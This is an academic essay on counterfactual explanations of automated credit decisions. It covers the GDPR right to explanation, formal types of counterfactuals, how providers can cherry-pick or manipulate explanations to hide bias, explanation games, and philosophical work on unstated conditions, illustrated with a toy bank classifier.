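In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but they wanted companies to provide counterfactuals anyway. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the Austrian phone customer's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that Article 15 of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation".

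The credit agency told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down because of the agency's actual assessment. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check them.

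The Court of Justice rejected both the bare formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It said only that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

That wording permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. A single counterfactual may well not be enough. If the toy bank tells the applicant only that a high income would have got her the loan, she does not learn that it also used her sex and her criminal record. Several counterfactuals would come closer to what the court describes.

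### Five kinds of counterfactual explanation

The term "counterfactual explanation" covers several promises that no single method can keep. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine desirable properties, or axioms, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible to satisfy for every classifier and instance. One of these combinations has three axioms:

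- **Success:** every instance gets at least one explanation.
- **Novelty:** an explanation contains only values that the instance does not already have.
- **Strong validity:** the values in the explanation guarantee a different class, whatever the other features are.

The toy bank shows the conflict. Under novelty, the applicant's explanation can use only a high income, being male, a fraud conviction and not owning a car. Someone with all four values matches every explanation built from them, but the bank refuses that person because of the conviction, so no such explanation can guarantee approval.

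The bank has to give up one of the axioms. If it gives up success, it may have nothing to tell her. If it gives up novelty, it can say "with a high income and no fraud conviction", which guarantees approval but includes a fact that was already true of her. If it gives up strong validity, it can say "with a high income", which is correct as long as everything else stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper call this weak validity.

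Working through all the axioms yields five types of explanation. "Necessary reasons" are values the instance has and would need to lose for its class to change, and "sufficient reasons" are values whose presence would change the class. The table gives the smallest examples of each type for the refused applicant.

| Type | What it promises | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Nobody who lacks any of these values gets refused | None |
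| Sceptical necessary reason | Replacing these values in any way, with the rest unchanged, reverses the refusal | Low income; not male |
| Global sufficient reason | Nobody with these values gets refused | High income and no conviction; male and no conviction |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same guarantee, using only values she lacks | None |
| Credulous sufficient reason | These new values reverse the refusal if the rest stays unchanged | High income; male |

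Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including Wachter and colleagues', produce credulous sufficient reasons. These are attractive because one always exists if the classifier uses more than one class, and because checking one is quick. For a classifier written as a logical formula, the checking time grows in proportion to the number of features. Checking either type of sufficient reason that comes with a guarantee is, in the worst case, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Finding even a credulous reason can be hard, though, because an unusual classifier may give only a few approvals among an enormous number of refusals.

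Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, since "your income" is shorter than a list of every income that would have led to approval. This advantage mostly disappears with numerical features. A sceptical necessary reason exists only if any other value would have changed the decision, but an applicant refused on £30,000 would have been refused on £29,999 too.

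## The middle view: accept an incomplete explanation but control what it omits

Two counterfactuals are true of the toy bank's refused applicant, one about her income and one about her sex. If the bank only has to give her one, it can choose the one about income, and she will not know that she has grounds to complain of discrimination.

Asher and colleagues accept that explanations have to be incomplete, because a complete one may be too long for people to grasp. But they do not want the bank alone to decide what to leave out. They call an explanation fair and adequate if it clears up whatever puzzled the person who asked for it and exposes any bias that affects her. *Counterfactual Models for Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, De Lara and colleagues, 2022) keeps this standard and adds models based on transport theory, which offer another way to choose the changed case that a counterfactual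 describes.

### Three things a counterfactual leaves out

Asher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of incompleteness. A counterfactual is deductively incomplete because it omits the conditions a proof would need, such as the applicant's clean record.

A counterfactual is globally incomplete because it omits other conditions that lead to the same outcome. The toy bank approves six possible applicants, of whom four have a high income and two are low-income men. Even if the bank adds the missing condition and says "with a high income and no fraud conviction", it still hasn't explained why it approves the two men.

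A counterfactual is locally incomplete if other counterfactuals are true of the same person. The counterfactual about income is locally incomplete because the one about sex is also true of the applicant.

In her case the global and local gaps look alike, since the missing fact in both is that men get better treatment. The gaps differ for a woman who has a high income and a fraud conviction. The bank refuses everyone with a conviction, so changing her income, her sex or both would not help her. The only minimal counterfactual true of her is "Without the conviction you would have got the loan", so it is locally complete. It is still deductively incomplete, because it doesn't state that it depends on her high income, and globally incomplete, because it doesn't mention that a man could get the loan on a low income.

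The deductive gap keeps a counterfactual short, and the global gap matters less to someone who asked only about her own case. Asher and colleagues are most worried about the local gap, because it lets the classifier's owner choose which true statement to give and avoid the embarrassing one.

### One refusal, several ways out

They call a prediction overdetermined if at least two different minimal changes would each reverse it. For yes-or-no features and two classes, this means that the instance has at least two contrastive sets. The applicant has two, {H} and {M}, so her refusal is overdetermined. The term refers to the number of ways to reverse a prediction, not the number of proofs, and her refusal has only one proof, {H, M}.

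Asher and colleagues also define what it means for a classifier to depend on a prejudicial factor. Let P be an operation that changes a data point, such as making the applicant male and leaving everything else alone. The classifier κ depends on P at the data point v if, for some other change Δ,

$$\kappa(v) = \kappa(\Delta(v)) = \text{refuse} \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(P(v)) = \kappa(P(\Delta(v))) = \text{approve}$$

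For the applicant, Δ can be giving up her car. With or without the car, the bank refuses her and would approve a man in her position. The definition therefore detects the dependence on sex.

It detects the dependence on income just as well. If P raises her income instead, both equations still hold. The mathematics can show that a feature matters, but we need the law or an ethical judgement to determine which features ought not to matter.

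The factor can be a property that the application form doesn't list as a feature. If the bank stopped asking for applicants' sex but still recorded whether they go by Mr or Ms, the form would contain nearly the same information. Asher and colleagues therefore count any property that some combination of the recorded features identifies exactly. Their definition excludes looser proxies, such as a postcode that only correlates with race.

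### Choosing a convenient explanation

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, whose model rejects Alice. Bob tells her that the model would have accepted her with a higher income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years, applies again and gets the loan. Bob had also found that the model would have accepted her first application if she were a man. He had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, and by that standard he should have given her this one, which changes only her gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's real criterion.

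With existing software, a provider in Bob's position can choose among many explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with fourteen features. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex. A provider can switch between algorithms, adjust the settings of one, or rerun a randomised one until it returns a convenient explanation. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, examined more than 192,000 explanations across 40 datasets, two models and 12 explanation methods. They concluded that a malicious provider can both keep chosen features out of an explanation and get chosen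 features in.

This freedom is harmless when everybody wants the same thing. Goethals and colleagues give the example of data scientists debugging their own company's model, who benefit from seeing many explanations. But a bank that faces a discrimination complaint has a reason to pick the explanation that suits it.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch the bank by rerunning its software. Using Adult, a standard dataset of census records, they trained a random forest and ran DiCE, a popular counterfactual program, with ten different random seeds, producing up to ten candidate explanations for each person. Their simulated provider avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

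Whether the auditor noticed depended on the criterion that the provider claimed to use. If the provider claimed to choose the candidate closest to the person's real data, checking ten people was enough to show that it often hadn't. If it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changed features, the auditor found no violations among the same ten people, because the candidates the provider preferred changed equally few features. Among 100 people, the auditor found only eight violations.

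Random variation makes this problem worse. In another test, Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the explanations that left out the sensitive features looked better. This can happen because DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first one that works, even if a better one exists.

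A provider can also pick its criterion after seeing the candidates. In a worked example from the same paper, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The candidate with the fewest changes is a man with an income of €28,000. Another candidate, with one more change, is still a woman but is a year older and has an income of €26,000 and a permanent job. If the provider says it minimises distance on rescaled features, it can present this second candidate, whose distance is 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are reasonable, and an auditor who reruns the code can confirm that it does what the provider said, but can't tell from the rerun which other criteria the provider tried first.

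### Models trained to mislead the search

In those experiments, the provider used an ordinary model and only chose among its counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained the model itself to mislead a hypothetical auditor. The auditor compares how far, on average, people from two groups would have to change their data to get a good outcome. If the averages are similar, the model seems fair.

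A search for the nearest counterfactual can get stuck at a more distant one, and the attack exploits this. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks together with a small secret shift to the input data. The search ended at a distant counterfactual for both groups when it started from the real data, but it found a much closer one for the favoured group when it started from the shifted data. In their illustration, the shift adds half a year to a male loan applicant's age.

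They tried this with four search methods on two datasets. In one, the model predicts whether US communities have violent crime. With Wachter and colleagues' search method, the average distance was 35.68 for mostly Black communities and 35.31 for the others, which would satisfy the auditor. After the shift, the distance for the favoured communities fell to 1.76. The manipulated model's accuracy would not have aroused suspicion either, at 80.9% against 81.2% for an ordinary model. Across all methods and both datasets, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. The effect was weaker on the other dataset, German credit data, where the search could change only seven features instead of 99.

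Unlike Bob's omission, this attack lets the model's owner hide that one group has an easier way to a good outcome. The counterfactuals that the auditor sees are true but demand larger changes than necessary. The closer counterfactual exists whether or not anyone shifts the data, so a search that is guaranteed to find the nearest one would expose it. Slack and colleagues call for methods with such guarantees, but on large networks these run into the computational limits of exact solvers. A defence that needs less computation is to start the search from a randomly disturbed point. With Wachter and colleagues' method, this cut the advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy also fell to 75.3%. The attacker has to know which search method the auditor will use, and the experiments covered only neural networks.

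Bob had already found the counterfactual that he kept from Alice, so a better search would not have helped her. Helping her would have required a rule about what a provider must disclose.

### Conditions for a fair and adequate set

Asher and colleagues put conditions on a set of counterfactuals, so no single counterfactual has to meet them all. Two of the conditions concern what they call the explainee's conundrum. On their account, people ask why something happened when a gap or a mistake in their beliefs kept them from expecting it.

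Suppose the toy bank's applicant thought that only her criminal record counted. Her understanding of the bank's rule has a gap, so the set must include a counterfactual that leaves her record alone, changes something she overlooked and leads to approval. The sentence about income does this. The woman in the paper's own example, who earns €50,000, might know that income counts but mistakenly think that hers is high enough. The bank corrects this mistake by telling her that she would have got the loan on €100,000.

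These two conditions make an explanation relevant, but the bank can satisfy both without mentioning sex. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving people several diverse counterfactuals, because the closest one is not always the most helpful. Diverse counterfactuals can still omit sex, since a bank that used more features could offer one about income, one about savings and one about years in a job.

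The third condition therefore deals with bias directly. For every prejudicial factor P, the set must contain a change Δ such that

$$\kappa(\Delta(v)) = \text{approve} \quad\text{and}\quad P(\Delta(v)) = \Delta(v)$$

The second equation means that applying P to the changed applicant makes no further difference. If P makes people male, the changed applicant must already be a man. "Had you been male, you would have got the loan" meets this condition, and together with the sentence about income it gives the applicant a fair and adequate explanation.

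Read literally, the formula is too weak, because "Had you been a man with a high income, you would have got the loan" also satisfies it. A bank could use this sentence to suggest that income was the real obstacle. Asher and colleagues clearly want more than that. For a bank that discriminates by race, they say the explanation must show that being white would have been enough for the applicant to get the loan on her actual salary. Banning superfluous changes easily repairs the formula. This would rule out the change of income in the first example, since a man with the applicant's low income would have got the loan anyway.

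All three conditions apply only within some distance d of the person's data. Asher and colleagues say that beyond this distance, the changed case is no longer about that person. They don't give a value for d because they say it depends on the person and on what the explainer believes about them. The low-income woman with a fraud conviction, for example, would need two changes to get the loan. The bank has to reveal that sex matters if the limit is two changes, but has nothing to disclose to her if the limit is one. If the bank sets the limit itself, it regains much of the control over omissions that the conditions were meant to remove.

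The account of puzzlement also fits some people badly. According to Asher and colleagues, someone who expected the refusal has no need to ask why it happened, and whether she guessed the bank's reasons correctly is a different question. But a woman who expects banks to discriminate has as good a claim to an explanation as anybody when a bank refuses her. The condition on bias still protects her, because it doesn't depend on what she believed.

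Nobody has shown that explanations built to this standard help real applicants. A peer reviewer of the 2022 article objected that it had no numerical experiments testing whether the proposed explanations are useful. Asher and colleagues replied that the paper was theoretical.

### Explanation games

An uncooperative bank will not volunteer the set of counterfactuals the applicant needs, so she has to get it by asking questions. Asher and colleagues model this as a two-player game. The bank knows the classifier and which counterfactuals satisfy the three conditions. The applicant knows neither, and she wins once she has worked out the whole set. She can always win eventually, but how long it takes depends on what the rules allow her to ask.

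| What the applicant may do | Example | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for another explanation | "What else would have happened with different data?" | Exponential search |
| Name the features to change | "What if only my sex had been different?" | PLS-complete |
| Claim that certain facts about her should have been enough | "My income and clean record should have been enough." | Number of moves proportional to the size of the set |

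If she may only ask for another explanation, the bank can keep giving her new but useless ones. The toy bank's four features allow fifteen different combinations of changes. The bank can start with "without a car, you would still have been refused" and save the change of sex alone until fifteenth. With 60 yes-or-no features, even a limit of three changes leaves 36,050 combinations, far more than anyone would sit through. (For any fixed limit, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features. The search is exponential if the limit may grow along with them.)

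By naming the features, the applicant can control what the explanation covers. In the toy example, she can expose the bias with one question about her sex. In general this is harder, because she may not know which combination of features to ask about. The low-income woman with a conviction would learn nothing by asking about her sex alone, since the bank also refuses men with convictions. She would have to ask about her sex and her conviction together.

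Asher and colleagues prove that this version is complete for PLS (polynomial local search). The goal in PLS problems is to find a solution that no small change can improve. Each step is quick, but the search may take an enormous number of them. The PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an algorithm that always solves them quickly. One of these is FLIP, the problem of finding a string of zeros and ones whose score, computed by a given circuit, can't be improved by flipping a single digit. The proof encodes FLIP as a search for the right counterfactuals, with each digit as a yes-or-no feature.

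The proof is only a sketch, and one step in it is doubtful. The proof measures progress with a score that is the same for every counterfactual outside the set the applicant needs. If every question one step away from her last one also gives a useless answer, no small change improves her score, and she is at a local optimum without having learned anything. So the result doesn't establish that local search would lead her to the right answer, even slowly.

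The third version adds a move called a challenge. The applicant claims that certain facts about her should have been enough for a loan, and the bank must correct or complete the claim. In Asher and colleagues' example, she says that her salary of €50,000 should have been enough. The bank can't deny this, because that salary is enough under other conditions. It must instead state the missing condition by telling her that she would have got the loan if she were white and had that salary. Each challenge gives her a useful counterfactual, and the number of moves she needs grows only in line with the number of counterfactuals in the set.

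### Holding the bank to its answers

That result requires the bank to be cooperative as well as honest. Suppose the toy bank's applicant says that her clean record should have been enough. "It would have been, with a high income" is a true completion, and it doesn't mention sex. In an overdetermined case there are several true completions, and an uncooperative bank will choose the harmless one. Asher and colleagues build cooperation into the rules by requiring an answer that helps to resolve her puzzle or reveals a bias. The challenge game is fast largely because it assumes the bank won't behave in the uncooperative way that made the other games slow.

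She can make a more specific claim, that her income, clean record and car should together have been enough. Any true completion must then mention her sex, because nothing else is left to change. But to make that claim she must already suspect the bank of sex discrimination, and then she could have asked directly what would have happened if she were male.

The rules also depend on the bank knowing what puzzles her. Asher and colleagues leave the problem of finding this out to future work. The move count doesn't include the computation the bank needs to produce each answer.

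When a model is secret, it is hard to make a company explain its predictions honestly. *ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations of confidential models. Such a proof can convince outsiders that a company did a computation correctly without showing them the model. It could stop a bank from inventing an explanation, but the bank could still compute ten counterfactuals correctly and disclose only the one it prefers.

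Banks also have a legitimate reason to limit questions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that people who collect enough explanations may be able to reconstruct the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a general tension between making such explanations useful and keeping the model hidden, and warns that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power. A regulator bound to secrecy could ask as many questions as it liked without this risk, so it would be better placed than the applicant to play the explanation game.

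Hinns and colleagues would rather limit the provider's choices in advance than detect abuse afterwards. They recommend that providers disclose their full procedure, that policy rather than the provider determine the random seeds, and that industries such as banking agree on common criteria for ranking explanations. For known prejudicial factors, a regulator could set an even simpler rule, requiring the bank to rerun every refused application with only the applicant's sex changed and report the result. This takes one extra run of the classifier per application and leaves the bank nothing to select. The rule would expose the bias against the applicant, but it would miss the low-income woman with a conviction, and it would fail if the bank used applicants' titles in place of sex.

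None of these measures would tell the applicant that her approval on a high income depends on a clean record. The fair and adequate set for her contains one sentence about income and one about sex, and neither mentions fraud. The challenge move doesn't help, because it covers only facts already true of her, and she doesn't have a high income yet. If she may name the features, she can ask what would happen with a high income and a fraud conviction, but she would have to think of that question herself.

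## Can the unstated conditions be written out?

A bank that wants to warn the applicant about her criminal record must work out which conditions its counterfactual depends on. In the toy example there is only one, and anyone can read it from the table. Philosophers who studied counterfactuals about everyday events, such as striking a match, found the conditions hard to state, and many concluded that no complete list exists. Whether a bank can write a complete list for its classifier depends on how classifiers differ from everyday events.

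### Goodman's missing premises

According to Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, someone who says "If that match had been scratched, it would have lighted" means that the lighting follows from the scratching together with the laws of nature and some true background conditions, such as that the match is well made and dry and that there is enough oxygen. A counterfactual is therefore a compressed argument, much like Hempel's elliptical explanations, and to judge it we must supply the missing premises. But it is difficult to say in general which truths may serve as premises.

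Some truths clearly may not be added as premises. Nobody scratched the match, but adding that fact would contradict the supposition that somebody did, and anything follows from a contradiction. The premises must therefore at least be compatible with the antecedent, the "if" part of the sentence. Chateaubriand (2011), in *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals*, reconstructs why compatibility is not enough. The match did not light, and this is compatible with somebody scratching it, since wet matches don't light. But if a well-made match with enough oxygen does not light when scratched, it cannot be dry. Adding the premise that the match did not light therefore lets us derive "If that match had been scratched, it would not have been dry", which is absurd when the match is in fact dry.

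The same thing can happen with the toy bank. The bank refused the applicant, which is compatible with a high income because the bank also refuses high earners with a fraud conviction. A high income, a refusal and the bank's rule together entail a conviction, so we could derive "With a high income, you would have had a fraud conviction."

These arguments fail because each uses a premise that would have been false had the antecedent been true, since the match would have lit and the bank would have approved the loan. Goodman therefore required the premises to be cotenable with the antecedent. A premise is cotenable with an antecedent if it is not the case that the premise would have been false had the antecedent been true. But this definition contains a counterfactual. To find out whether "the bank refused her" is cotenable with "she has a high income", we must already know whether the bank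 would have refused her with a high income, which is what we wanted to find out. Goodman recognised that the definition is circular.

In 1957 the logician W. T. Parry proposed a rule restricting the unstated premises. When we suppose that Jones is in Carolina, we set aside where Jones really is and leave other things as they are, so no premise may contain information about Jones's actual location. Goodman replied that this rule covers only counterfactuals about location and that "about" is too vague. If Jones is really in South Dakota, then Jones is in a state whose name contains the word "South". Parry's formal version of the rule allows this premise, and from it we can derive that if Jones were in Carolina, Jones would be in South Carolina. Chateaubriand thinks that Parry's informal idea survives the objection, and that the real task is to separate legitimate background information from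 illegitimate.

For a classifier, that separation is easy. The legitimate premises are the applicant's values on the features that the antecedent does not change, here her sex, record and car. The class is not a legitimate premise, because the program recomputes it from the altered application. This rule does not use counterfactuals, so it avoids the circularity. It does assume that changing one entry on the form leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true in the applicant's life.

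David Lewis's closest-world test doesn't require a list of premises. Smith's *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy* explains that Lewis pictures possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar ones innermost, and considers only the smallest sphere that contains a world where the antecedent is true. For the applicant, that sphere contains the data points that differ from hers in at most one feature. We can show that the counterfactual about income is true without mentioning fraud, because the only high-income point in the sphere has her clean record. The test can establish whether the counterfactual is true, but it doesn't identify the conditions that its truth depends on.

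### "Unless something interferes"

Philosophers of science found the same difficulty with general laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Canfield and Lehrer pointed out in 1961 that a thread loaded beyond its tensile strength breaks, but not if a magnet counteracts the weight. We can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but then we must also exclude everything else that could keep the thread from breaking. They argued, against the deductive view, that this leads to an infinite regress. A Hempel-style explanation of why a thread broke also has to exclude magnets, so proofs about physical events have unstated conditions, as counterfactuals do.

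The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished the comparative and exclusive readings of "other things being equal". An exclusive clause assumes that nothing disturbs the connection. It is definite if it names the disturbances it rules out, and indefinite if it rules out all disturbances, whatever they are.

Indefinite clauses face a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Marc Lange, who attributed it to Hempel. "Birds can fly" is false of penguins and of birds with broken wings, so the law needs a clause that allows for exceptions. If we replace the clause with a list of exceptions, somebody will find another exception and the law will be false. If we leave the clause open, the law amounts to "birds can fly unless something stops them", which seems trivially true.

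One response, from Pietroski and Rey, is to treat the open clause as a promise that whoever asserts the law will name the interfering factor if an exception turns up. A bank could make the same promise about its counterfactuals, but the applicant would then not learn that fraud convictions matter until the bank had refused her a second time.

Smith denies that such clauses are either abbreviated lists or trivial, and thinks they are "needed precisely when no explicit list of background provisos is available". On this account, we evaluate a counterfactual containing "other things being equal" at the most normal worlds in which the antecedent holds, instead of the most similar ones. Suppose some friends didn't go to the cricket because it rained. They could only have gone by train, and, unknown to them, a mechanical fault had stopped all the trains. "If it had not rained, we would have gone"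 is false, because the trains are also out of service in the most similar dry worlds. "If it had not rained, then other things being equal we would have gone" can still be true, because it is more normal for trains to run.

This is plausible for everyday speech, but it would make a poor standard for explaining decisions. On Smith's reading, the bank could truthfully tell the low-income woman with a fraud conviction that with a high income she would, other things being equal, have got the loan, since it is more normal not to have a conviction. She could then reach a high income and be refused again, and the bank's statement would still be true. Smith accepts that one cannot conclude C from A and "if A, then other things being equal C". An applicant needs to be able to draw that conclusion, so the bank has to list the conditions.

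### Why a classifier is different

A bank's classifier applies a fixed function to a fixed number of features, so everything that could overturn an approval can be listed. At most, the list includes every entry on the application form. By contrast, nobody can list everything that might keep a bird from flying.

Liu and Lorini designed a logic for reasoning about such lists. Its basic formula, [X]φ, is true at a data point if φ holds at every data point that has the same values on the features in the set X. The companion formula ⟨X⟩φ requires φ to hold at only one of them. With these two formulas we can express both kinds of explanation and the step between them:

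| Formula | True of | In words |
|---|---|---|
| [H, M] refuse | The applicant | Her income and sex guarantee refusal |
| ⟨M, F, O⟩ approve | The applicant | Approval is possible with her sex, record and car unchanged |
| [H, M, F, O] approve | The witness with a high income | The complete altered application guarantees approval |
| [H, F] approve | The witness with a high income | A high income and no conviction guarantee approval |

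The third formula is trivially true, because only one data point matches the complete application. We write out the conditions by removing features from the brackets as long as approval remains certain, which gives the fourth formula.

Liu and Lorini also show how to translate Lewis's counterfactuals into this logic. The translation finds the largest number of features that can keep their values while the antecedent holds, then requires the antecedent to imply the consequent whichever set of that many features is held fixed. In the toy bank, at most three features can keep their values if the applicant has a high income, and those three must be M, F and O. The counterfactual about income is therefore equivalent to [M, F, O](high income → approve). The bracketed list is complete but longer than necessary.

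All this depends on the number of features being finite. Liu and Lorini describe a classifier with infinitely many yes-or-no features. A data point with "yes" everywhere gets class 1, and any data point with exactly one "no" gets class 0. Fixing any finite number of features at "yes", even the first million, doesn't guarantee class 1, because a single "no" among the rest would change the class. The all-"yes" point therefore has no deductive explanation. "Birds can fly" resembles this case, since there is always another possible exception, but an application form has a finite number of questions.

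What happens to an applicant depends on more than the classifier. The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished generalizations that we can make precise in their own vocabulary from those that need the vocabulary of another science. "People with high incomes get approved" belongs to the first group, because the bank can state the exception using a feature on its form. "If you have a high income and no conviction, you will get the money" belongs to the second, because the outcome also depends on events that are not features and that nobody can list in full. For example, the bank might replace the model, a manager might overrule it, or a clerk might mistype the income.

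In 1988 Hempel used the term "proviso" for the assumption that no factors matter in a particular application of a theory except those already taken into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between needing such an assumption to apply a law and having an open clause in the law itself. The toy bank's rule has no open clause, but a prediction about next year's loan does need a proviso. The bank could at least tell the applicant that its explanation holds only while the bank uses its current model.

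### Adding conditions one at a time

Asher and colleagues add a third statement to their pair about an income of €100,000 and a fraud conviction: the bank would have lent the money after all if a court had later overturned the conviction and the applicant had received a medal. All three can be true together.

In ordinary logic, "if A then C" entails "if A and B then C". This step, called strengthening the antecedent, is invalid for counterfactuals because adding B can change which case is nearest. The applicant has no conviction in the nearest case with a high income, so that case differs from the nearest one with both a high income and a conviction.

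We can reproduce the sequence by adding a fifth feature, V, to the toy bank, which records whether a court has overturned a conviction. Suppose the bank ignores overturned convictions, so it approves a loan exactly when (H or M) and (not F or V). The applicant starts with V=0.

| Supposition about the applicant | Features changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Refuse |
| High income | 1 | Approve |
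| High income and a fraud conviction | 2 | Refuse |
| High income and a fraud conviction, later overturned | 3 | Approve |

Adding facts to a deductive explanation cannot switch the outcome back and forth like this, because the explanation guarantees the outcome whatever else is true. We can use this difference to check whether a counterfactual has left something out. If a further supposition can reverse the stated outcome without contradicting the sentence, the sentence depends on an unstated condition. "With a high income" fails this test, because adding a fraud conviction would lead to a refusal. "With a high income and no fraud conviction" passes, because no added fact about her sex or her car would lead to a refusal, and adding a conviction would contradict the sentence.

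Asher and colleagues define the flip degree as the number of times the outcome changes as the suppositions become more specific. In the table, the flip degree is three. In the original bank with four features, the applicant's flip degree is two, because nothing there cancels the effect of a conviction. Asher and colleagues call a classifier nearly constant around a person if no further changes restore the original decision after a minimal change has reversed it. The flip degree is then one.

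For yes-or-no features and two classes, a flip degree of one means that a minimal counterfactual has no unstated conditions. Any data point with the new values differs from the person's data by the minimal change and perhaps some further changes, and none of those further changes can reverse the decision again. The new values alone therefore guarantee the new class.

The low-income woman with a fraud conviction is in this position at the four-feature bank. She needs a high income and no fraud conviction to get the loan, and once she has both, neither her sex nor her car affects the decision. The counterfactual "With a high income and no fraud conviction, you would have got the loan" is therefore a complete guarantee for her.

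The flip degree shows whether a counterfactual leaves conditions unstated, but not how many. For example, a bank might approve every applicant who has a high income and none of 58 disqualifying marks. For an applicant with a low income and no marks, the flip degree is only two, but the counterfactual about income depends on 58 unstated conditions.

Asher and colleagues also suggest using the flip degree to evaluate the classifier. They argue that a high flip degree makes the classifier's behaviour hard to explain and may mean that its developers chose poor features. But sensible exceptions also raise the flip degree. The bank that disregards overturned convictions has a higher flip degree than the one that counts them, but it treats people more fairly.

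### From one counterfactual to a proof of the approval

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation that includes its own conditions. It has three parts: a set Y of features to change, a witness w, and a support S. The witness has new values for the features in Y and otherwise matches the person's data v. The support is a set of features outside Y that have to keep their actual values. Together they must guarantee the new class q:

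$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in Y} (x_i = w_i)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = q\big)$$

Every data point with the new values on Y and the old values on S gets class q, whatever its other features are. Y must be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of its changes would be enough. For the applicant, Y is {H} and S is {F}, so a high income and no fraud conviction guarantee approval. Her sex and her car appear in neither set, so they can take any value.

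One person can have some counterfactuals that need support and others that don't. In the paper's example, a classifier gives class 1 if x₃ is 1 or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the data point (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. Changing x₃ to 1 guarantees class 1 without support, but changing x₂ to 1 guarantees it only if x₁ stays at 1. If both changes were equally easy, changing x₃ would be safer.

The definition on its own also permits a useless support. If S contains every unchanged feature, the guarantee covers only the witness. Ignatiev and colleagues use this trivial choice to prove that the sets Y allowed by their definition are exactly the contrastive sets. Every contrastive set therefore has a support, and the practical problem is to find one without unnecessary features.

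Their solution is to compute a deductive explanation of the witness's class. Some of the values in it are new, and the rest, which are the person's own, form the support. This works only if the explanation contains all the changed features, and the minimality of Y ensures that it does. Suppose an explanation of the applicant's approval left out one of the changes. If we undid that change, the bank would still approve the loan, because the explanation doesn't depend on it. But then a smaller set of changes would have been enough, and Y would not be minimal.

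The argument fails when a counterfactual changes more features than necessary. "Had you been a man with a high income, you would have got the loan" changes both sex and income, but being male and having no conviction are enough to guarantee approval. A proof from those two conditions leaves out income, so it cannot be the written-out form of the counterfactual.

The algorithm has two stages, each a version of the deletion algorithm. It first looks for a minimal set of changes by returning features to their actual values one at a time, and then removes unnecessary conditions from the witness. If it considers the applicant's sex first, the run looks like this:

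| Stage | Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the changes | Keep M=0. Is approval possible? | Yes, with H=1 | Leave M unchanged |
| | Also keep H=0. Is approval possible? | No | H must change |
| | Keep M=0 and F=0. Is approval possible? | Yes, with H=1 | Leave F unchanged |
| | Also keep O=1. Is approval possible? | Yes, with H=1 | Leave O unchanged |
| Find the support | Fix H=1, F=0, O=1 and free M. Is approval certain? | Yes | Drop M |
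| | Fix H=1, O=1 and free F as well. Is approval certain? | No, F=1 leads to refusal | Keep F |
| | Fix H=1, F=0 and free O as well. Is approval certain? | Yes | Drop O |

The second stage skips H because every proof of the approval must include it. With 60 features and a single change, the algorithm needs at most 60 tests in the first stage and 59 in the second, although each test can be slow for a large model.

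The order of the features affects which explanation the applicant gets. If the first stage begins with income, it shows that approval is still possible at H=0, because a man would get the loan, and it returns the set {M}. The bank's explanation would then be "had you been male, with no fraud conviction". A bank that controls the order can therefore avoid giving the explanation about sex, even if it states the conditions of the explanation it does give.

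Even a sufficient list of the unstated conditions may leave out alternatives that would also support the counterfactual. Suppose a bank overlooks convictions for people who have a guarantor, and an applicant with a low income has both a clean record and a guarantor. If the applicant's income were high, either of these would be enough for approval, so the algorithm returns only one, depending on the order in which it checks them. If the bank names only the guarantor, the applicant may go to great lengths to keep the guarantor, not knowing that a clean record would be enough.

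With numerical features, the support also depends on how large a change the witness makes. Suppose a bank gives one point for every £10,000 of income and one point for a car, and approves anyone with at least five points. An applicant with £30,000 and a car has four. On £40,000 she would get the loan only if she kept the car, but on £50,000 she would get it either way. The nearest counterfactual requires the smallest raise but depends on an additional condition. Ignatiev and colleagues include an optional step that moves the witness further from the point where the decision changes, which can shorten the support.

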